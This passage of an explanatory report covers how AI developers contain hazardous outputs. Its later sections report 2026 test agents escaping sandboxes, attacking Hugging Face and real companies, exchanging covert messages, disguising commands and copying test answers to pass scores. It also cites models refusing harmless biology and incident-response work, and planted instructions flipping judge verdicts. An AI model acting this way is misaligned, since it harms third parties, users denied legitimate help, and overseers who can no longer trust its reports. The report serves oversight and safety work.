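The probe and the separate classifier did better together than either did alone. They also agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, so they are less likely to fail together from a common cause than two checks of the same kind.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares it with the earlier designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it got answers to more than five of the test's eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

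| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

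The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first row. If the new system were no more robust than the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak against the final system. Experts outside the programme did find some against the version in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. These classifiers make an attack slow and expensive, which deters most people but may not deter a well-funded group.

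### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when hazardous requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a check catches 95% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are hazardous, and the check catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

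In general, if a share b of requests is hazardous, the check catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of alarms that are right is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Raising c to 100% hardly changes the result, since 100 correct alarms out of 10,100 is still about 1%. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of its value in the example.

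This makes it impractical for people to review every alarm before the user gets an answer. At five minutes each, 10,095 alarms would take about 840 hours. Reviewers would see about 105 false alarms for every real one, so they would get used to clicking "harmless" and might click it for a real one. They would also never see the five hazardous requests that the check missed.

Refusing automatically is more practical because a false alarm denies one user one answer. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, 10 million exchanges would lead to about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges were hazardous, at most 100 of those refusals (2%) could be correct.

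Human reviewers are more useful after a second automatic check has reduced the number of alarms. Suppose the second check also catches 95% of the hazardous requests it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, and a person can read 190 cases carefully. However, the two checks together miss about ten hazardous requests, compared with five for the first check alone. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, many more false alarms will reach the reviewers.

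False alarms also fall unevenly on users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. If a system refused 0.05% of all requests, and all those refusals fell on the 1% of requests that were about biology, it would refuse 5% of biology requests. Repeated alarms from one account may therefore come from an attacker or from a virologist doing legitimate work.

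### Different limits for different people

One way to spare the virologist is to let the limit depend on both the content and who is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biological questions into three sets for this purpose.

| Risk set | What it covers | Test questions | Who should get an answer |
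| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow group of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | 249 | Only specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed methods that have legitimate uses but could also do serious harm | 149 | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including basic facts about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

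They also recommend that developers remove material in the first set from the data they train models on.

BioTIER tests whether models refuse the right questions, and does no filtering itself. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions. The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times, and a jury of three language models judged whether each reply contained what the question asked for. On the 398 questions in the two restricted sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stricter models also tended to refuse harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the Related Biology set, while most models answered more than 98%. Its unnecessary refusals were mainly on topics close to the restricted ones.

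A developer can make a model refuse more of the restricted questions without making it refuse many more of the harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. In the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Such a score may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

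The test also found a common-cause failure across companies. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme in the most dangerous set. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, but it accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered when they shouldn't have.

Marshall and colleagues tested the models with the access any member of the public would have, so the results don't show how well a middle tier for verified researchers would work. They describe the main difficulties with such a tier as unsolved. Researchers may share their login details, impostors may fake an affiliation, and verifying someone's identity reveals little about their intent. The study also didn't test jailbreaks, languages other than English or conversations of more than one turn, or measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone.

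### Harm assembled from harmless pieces

The lack of longer conversations matters because a person can ask for something dangerous in parts. American secrecy law has long addressed this problem. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that qualifies as secret and that no single item reveals. A building's floor plan, guard rota and delivery schedule may each be harmless, but together they show when somebody could walk in unseen.

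A check that examines each answer separately cannot detect connections between answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue more generally in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can guarantee safety without severely restricting what a model can do, because people can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one.

Needing many pieces can also make an attacker less likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps, and assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak gets nearly all the answers at once, and a patient one can keep trying at each step. The estimate also depends on the filter recognising each step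 as dangerous, which it won't if the pieces are harmless by themselves.

A check can catch harm assembled from separate pieces only if it keeps track of the earlier pieces. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built such a check for human genome editing, where AI agents now draw up plans that automated laboratories may eventually carry out. The agent submits its plan as a structured form, and the software checks five things: the material to be inserted, its location in the genome, the type of edit, whether children would inherit it, and its overall scale. The software then allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it. A flagged plan goes ahead with review if the user is a verified researcher and otherwise waits, while a refused plan stays refused for all users.

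The software discards any free text around the plan before checking the plan, so no argument written there can change the verdict. Language models are less reliable as judges. When Ali and colleagues used two open-weight models as judges, instructions planted in the input changed a blocking verdict to "allow" in three to five of every six trials. A more advanced model resisted all 22 attempts.

A separate monitor logs the whole session, adds up the sizes of small edits and looks for fragments that fit together. Ali and colleagues tested it on 120 forbidden plans, each split into steps that would pass individually, and it caught all 120. The plans used only the two kinds of splitting that the monitor was designed to detect, 60 of each, so Ali and colleagues call this a test that the mechanism works and leave unfamiliar kinds of splitting as an open problem.

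Ali and colleagues also tested the software for false refusals, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If it wrongly refuses a share q of such plans, the chance of no refusals in n independent plans is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 288 gives an upper bound on q of 1.03% at 95% confidence. But 280 of the plans came from one template and differed only in the gene name, and the other eight came from two more templates. Counting each template as one plan gives n = 3 and a bound of 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both bounds and claim no guarantee for real use.

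Screening the inserted material proved harder. Ali and colleagues' best classifier caught 72% of a set of toxins standing in for the real agents of concern (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%). It wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless sequences, about eleven times the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example. The released software uses a simpler method. Ali and colleagues leave it to others to verify the researchers and to make sure that the form describes what the user intends, because a check on a false form is worthless.

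A session log also doesn't record what the same person asks elsewhere. In Marshall and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding five more models brought the total to 388. Anyone can therefore collect most of the pieces from the most permissive model, and a company with a stricter model never sees those requests.

Keeping the log creates a risk too. The monitor has to store the parts to recognise a dangerous whole, so its log may become the kind of compilation that the secrecy rule covers. The organisation would then have to guard the log as a hazardous output.

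### Traits that pass through harmless text

All of these checks look for harm in the content of an answer or plan, but the cat experiment described earlier showed that model output can carry something that isn't in its content. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called "subliminal learning", in 2025.

Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student shared a base model, meaning both started as copies of the same trained model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation. If the two models start with identical parameters, then under suitable conditions training the student on anything the teacher wrote, even text unrelated to the trait, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. In their tests the effect did not appear between models that started from different random parameters, which suggested that a common starting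 point was necessary.

Later results disagree about this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) took two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and trained each on number lists from a teacher version of the other that favoured cats, dogs or tigers. The preference didn't transfer in either direction. The Qwen student named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training on the OLMo teacher's lists and 1.2% after. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the models' starting parameters, training data, size and architecture, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them. However, one of its two set-ups gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which hold more information than the text alone. The Qwen and OLMo experiment covered only one pair of models and three animals, so it can't rule out transfer between other pairs.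 A shared base model probably makes the effect more likely, but a developer can't assume that using a different one prevents it.

The effect also varies between models that do share a base. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, but the effect was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

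The replication also found that narrowing the range of answers in the number task made the transfer stronger. This is a problem for the approach in the previous section, which treats a narrower channel as safer. That approach limits how much information a system can convey in one answer, but a student model trains on thousands of answers, and a slight bias in each can add up.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced the effect to a small number of positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Masking those positions during training mostly removed the effect. An inspector couldn't find them by reading the numbers, because finding them requires comparing what several models would have written. The same paper reports that other researchers have passed on backdoors this way. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that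 a particular input switches on, and inheriting one is much more serious than inheriting a fondness for cats.

This is a risk when someone trains a model on the output, not when a person reads it. Developers often train models on text from their own models, which are the most likely to share a base model. For instance, Sharma and colleagues made their prototype classifiers by fine-tuning the same model the classifiers were meant to guard, using text written by a language model. There is no evidence that the classifiers picked up anything harmful from that text, but checking it for forbidden content would not have revealed the problem if they had.

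A developer can examine the student instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how to identify an acquired trait from the changes training made to the student's parameters, without seeing the training data. The method works on students trained with LoRA, the small add-on described earlier.

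## How are hazardous outputs stored and studied?

After blocking an answer, an AI developer may need the text to check whether it was actually hazardous, so someone has to store it where it can be studied without doing damage. AI developers have no agreed procedure for this, but newsrooms, nuclear agencies and computer security teams have each had to solve parts of the problem.

### From arrival to disposal

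Quarantine starts before anyone opens the file. The operator saves the output without displaying it and computes its hash, so that later readers can confirm it hasn't changed. The operator then carries it to an isolated machine, for example on a write-once disc that stays there. Some organisations instead transfer it through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

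Few people should be able to open the file, because each one adds to the risk of a leak. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the yearly risk is about 2% with four people and about 18% with forty. Requiring two people to be present makes theft harder, since both would have to agree to it, but does little to prevent a mistake that both are likely to make.

The examiners begin with whatever exposes them least. They check the file's size and type, then look at a plain picture or a short extract, and read the full text only if they still can't judge it. They run a program only when reading it hasn't been enough, and then on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) that they delete afterwards. Their decoders, reference databases and AI models have to be inside already, because searching an outside website would reveal something about the file to its operators.

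Much less information should leave quarantine than entered it. A verdict chosen from "harmless", "send to the maintainer" and "destroy" carries under two bits, and a person can write it on paper. But a maintainer who has to fix a flaw needs the whole report, so the organisation sends an encrypted copy. Keeping the report secret then also depends on the maintainer's security.

The last decision is whether to keep the file. Each year it is kept adds to the risk of a leak, so it makes sense to set a date to destroy it unless somebody gives a reason to keep it. Destroying it means finding every copy, including backups and the logs of the model that wrote it. This is easier if the operator encrypted the file at the start, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. A hash commitment is one reason to keep a file, because it proves nothing if nobody can produce the matching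 document.

### Opening a document as a picture

Journalists face a version of this problem every day. *Digital safety*, a guide from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), says that advising them not to open suspicious documents is impractical because their work requires them to open files from strangers. Even a PDF that doesn't harm the computer can reveal the reader's location by loading an image from a remote server.

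Dangerzone is a free program that deals with such files by partial decoding. Micah Lee developed it at the media company First Look Media, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now maintains it. The Dangerzone project describes the conversion as follows:

1. The program opens the document in a sandbox with no network access and converts it to a PDF, if it isn't one already.
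2. Still inside the sandbox, it turns each page into pixels, a long list of red, green and blue values.
3. Outside the sandbox, it builds a new PDF from the pixels.

The program also uses text recognition to make the new file searchable, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026). In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, Lee compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in.

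Pixels are a good choice because they give an attacker little to exploit. A PDF or word-processor file can contain links, fonts, small programs and other files, and the software that opens it has to handle them all. A pixel's colour is three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and every number in that range is valid.

Dangerzone still has to run the original file through a complicated decoder, the step that worried Hippke and Learned, but it does so in a sandbox that limits what a successful attack can do. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone*, a document that takes over the sandbox has no network connection for sending information out. It could still control the pixels that leave the sandbox and so show the reader a false page, but it would have to break out to do more. Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024), in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, describe adding gVisor, software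 that puts another layer between the sandboxed program and the computer's operating system. How much this helps depends on whether the same flaw could defeat both layers.

The copy loses anything that a picture of a page can't hold. Links stop working, spreadsheet formulas become the numbers they displayed, and sound and video disappear. The copy also loses hidden comments and the record of who edited the file, which an investigator might have wanted. Text recognition can misread a digit, so anyone who relies on the searchable text should check it against the image.

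Like Hippke and Learned's printed picture, the copy is safe for the computer but not necessarily for the reader. It preserves persuasive writing, legible exploit code and any secret message hidden in the choice of words. Text recognition may even make the code easier to copy. The number lists in the cat experiment would also survive, and could still influence a model trained on them. If the reader gives the copy to an AI system, that system also receives any instructions planted in the text.

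This is a very wide channel, in the sense used earlier for oracles. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million pixels, or 6.5 million colour values, so a sender can convey almost anything. A conversion like Dangerzone's is a sensible first step for an AI output in an unfamiliar format, but somebody still has to decide who may look at the result.

### Forty thousand molecules

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who produced the list of toxic molecules described in the first section, had to make that decision without a procedure. They worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for drugs for rare diseases, and were preparing a talk on misuse for a security conference in Switzerland. Their model normally avoids toxic molecules. They made it favor them instead, and it generated about 40,000 in under six hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery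 Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the computer was a 2015 Mac.

According to Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Urbina and Ekins looked up some of the highest-ranked molecules on the list in a public database to see whether they already existed, and found a known chemical weapon. (Such a lookup can reveal a structure to whoever runs the database, so a planned quarantine would have its own copy of the database.) The two thought about deleting everything, but realised that other people could generate a similar list or might already have done so. Urbina encrypted the file and kept it on a computer with no internet connection.

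They also decided not to study the list further, and according to Scientific American, they did not even use a computer to narrow down the results. This was probably the safest choice, but it left unclear how dangerous the list is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the warning "a little bit too alarmist", because an idea is a long way from a weapon. Testing could have shown whether she was right about this list, but it would have required making the molecules.

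The researchers told the conference about the experiment and published an article in 2022, but kept the list to themselves. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later slide presentation by Ekins, describes how much was cut from the article. The researchers first censored themselves, and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the text before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. The reviewers could see details of the method that readers could not. Publication took five months, and the journal then accidentally released the article before telling the researchers. This did little harm because the sensitive parts were already gone, but the accidental release of an earlier draft would have been harder to put right.

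In March 2022 Ekins briefed White House officials, who asked whether he had locked the information away and then whether they could have it. He refused them, and he also refused other scientists. This limited the number of copies. It also prevented government chemists from using the list to check whether existing detectors would recognise the new molecules, though a government could generate its own list.

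The list may not have been the most hazardous thing the researchers had. Ekins told Radiolab that it was bad enough to publish an article telling people how to do it. In Bostrom's terms, the list is a data hazard and the article is an idea hazard, and an air gap can contain only the list. Ekins advises researchers in his slides to ask before they start whether they should do the work at all, and to plan how they will share the results.

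### Answers that are secret by law

Ekins could decide who saw his list, but an AI company may not have that freedom with an answer about nuclear weapons. In the United States, the answer may be legally secret from the moment the model writes it, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, whoever produced it. Most official secrets, by contrast, become secret when an official classifies them.

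Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that this rule may well cover AI answers, including those assembled from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article about the hydrogen bomb. The journalist had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together. The court temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson accept that this ruling doesn't bind other courts.

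The government has seldom used the power against private work. Secrecy News once called a private company's process for enriching uranium the only case, then issued a correction after a Department of Energy official recalled at least one more. Zhang and Henderson add an earlier example, in which the government classified the work of a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976.

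Criminal penalties for disclosure apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' public warnings about nuclear risk could count as evidence that they had reason to believe this. They also suggest that if people can retrieve restricted data from a model with open weights, the weights may be secret. Perhaps only the outputs are secret if the developer keeps the model behind a working filter.

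This makes testing difficult. Most of a company's staff aren't cleared to know the right answer, and an official who confirmed that the model had got it right would give away the secret. Anthropic's solution was to let the government do the testing. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company's team could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

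Anthropic also wanted to keep its users' conversations private, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts, and NNSA checked the results. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. The test is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in real use, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

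Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

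Another approach is to run the model where secret data is already kept. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and NNSA had worked for over a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. NNSA (2026) has since launched a cloud environment for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. A model running in such an environment writes its answers to machines already approved to hold them, but people who read the answers can still take the information elsewhere.

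### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops attacks that need a network connection. Nobody can log in from the internet, and malicious software that gets inside can't fetch new instructions or send files out over a network. Moving data by hand is also slow, which gives people more time to notice a problem.

However, to be useful, an isolated machine must receive material and return results, and each transfer could carry something unintended in or out. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, disclosed that a flash drive had brought malicious software into US military networks, including classified ones, in 2008. Stuxnet, a program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is also thought to have reached an isolated plant on removable drives. In both cases the air gap kept out remote attackers, but security still depended on people checking what they carried in.

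People can also carry stored material out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from military networks kept apart from the internet and gave them to WikiLeaks. Separating the networks couldn't prevent this, because her job gave her access to them. A search at the door might find a disc, but not a short recipe an examiner has memorised or a belief they have picked up from a persuasive text.

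Lampson's covert channels can also be physical. Researchers have made isolated computers signal to nearby receivers through sound, light and radio emissions. Most of these demonstrations needed malicious software already on the machine. The signals were usually slow, so they are a bigger threat to short secrets, such as encryption keys, than to large files.

Software inside an air gap can also be weak, because updates have to arrive by hand and an isolated machine may go unpatched for longer. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, in which the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems".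 The official was more cautious, saying that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The result suggests that anything that crosses an air gap may find serious flaws on the other side. It is not evidence that an AI can cross one, since the agencies took part in the tests.

### When the tools refuse to help

Some material is too long for people to examine without AI, and a commercial model may refuse to read it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026 after AI agents broke into its systems (the next section covers the attack). Its staff wanted a model to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

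Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that analyzing the attack meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing events with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

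A legal commentary correctly concludes that safeguards constrained the defence and not the attack in this incident (Mondaq, 2026). However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its models' safeguards for a test. The incident therefore shows that safeguards can hinder a defender, but it provides no evidence about how well they stop an attacker when they are on. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

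Providers could reduce the burden on defenders by verifying them in advance. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted security partners after the attack, but a victim needs that access before an attack begins. Even approved users can lose access to a hosted model. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a government directive.

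Kelley and Hugging Face both recommend having a vetted model ready to run in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that security teams should test their AI tools on real malicious material before they need them, since a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to handle an actual exploit.

A model that an organisation runs itself also suits quarantine better. Everything an examiner submits to a hosted model goes to an outside provider, whereas Hugging Face kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, on its own machines. Open weights made it easier to contain the material under study, although they also make the model itself impossible to contain and let attackers download it.

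Hostile material can influence the model that reads it. In tests by Ali and colleagues, instructions planted in the input changed the verdicts of open-weights models acting as judges. An attacker who expects an AI to investigate could plant similar instructions in a log. The safest arrangement is to run the model inside the quarantine, without network access or permission to change anything, and to have a person check its main conclusions against the original record.

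## Have the sandboxes for testing AI models held?

A developer can study a finished file on a machine with no network, but has to let a model act to find out what it can do. Test sandboxes exist for that purpose, and in 2026 several of them failed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, Anthropic's ran on machines with an unnoticed internet connection, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

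### What a test sandbox consists of

In the sandbox described in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each test run had its own container with tools such as a command line and the programming language Python. Separate network rules controlled what the container could reach. Agents often need to install software, which normally comes from public websites, so OpenAI let them install it from an internal package store, a commercial product called Artifactory. The agents couldn't contact the internet directly, but they could send requests to the store, and the store could contact the internet.

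In ExploitGym, the test behind the OpenAI incident, an agent receives a known flaw in real software and has to turn it into a working attack. It proves the attack works by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. ExploitGym has 898 of these tasks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

Developers run such tests with some safeguards switched off. A classifier that blocks cyberattacks would also block the test, so the score would measure the classifier instead of the model. OpenAI wants a score without safeguards because it has to decide how strong they should be before it releases the model. This is a good reason, but a model of unknown ability then runs with fewer protections than a commercial product, and the sandbox has to contain what the missing safeguards would have blocked.

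Testers could keep some of those protections. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. A monitor that allows attacks on the practice target and blocks attacks on anything else wouldn't lower a model's score. But testers would have to specify which systems are part of the test, and in two of the cases below they hadn't stated this explicitly to the agents.

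### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, looking for a different file, left a note in the store asking any agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found what these two had left and added their own notes, so agents that were supposed to be working separately were exchanging messages through the store. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

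Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which the responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the store crashed, and OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

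The repair held for about a day. On 8 July agents used another previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet and also set up a new message board.

METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, investigated what happened next with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had been given didn't allow an attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

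OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they got by cheating. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox. In both accounts, the agents carried out a break-in lasting several days only to get a passing score.

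Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a product. Along the way they used an account at a second company and broke into an application hosted by a customer of a third company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

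Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them in response to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and 55 days after they had first used a flaw in the store to get it.

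METR's review is independent, with some limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The review therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May. The researchers also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

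They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as other commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally read. Both statements can be true if there is a separate record that the agents can't write to, and any tester who relies on logs will need one.

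### A test that was online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and identified three incidents the next day. The incidents involved six runs and three models, and the earliest dated from April.

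All three happened in exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. As in ExploitGym, the model had to find a flag on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but unknown to either company, a configuration error had left the machines connected.

In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the simulated target, found the real company and broke in, partly through weak passwords. It took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real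 systems, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. A third model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

According to WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic discovered the earliest incident about three months after it happened, and only because a competitor's announcement had prompted a search.

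In September Anthropic found a fourth case of unauthorised access to other people's systems, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests, which makes this a common-cause failure. When one firm builds tests for several developers, a mistake in its set-up can expose all of them.

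Other developers had trouble too. InfoCom reports that Meta's model Muse Spark breached an outside company because of a similar error in testing, which Meta confirmed in August. It also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the limits of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied test answers from the code-sharing website GitHub. Google's case appears to have been milder. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), mentions in passing that Google coaxed Gemini into "gently savaging some websites".

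Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to do what their developers intend. None of the models tried to escape, and their instructions wrongly described everything within reach as simulated. That explanation fits the model that stopped, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 worked out that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on. In two of its four runs, it decided that the company must have been included in the exercise on purpose.

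### A test that was online on purpose

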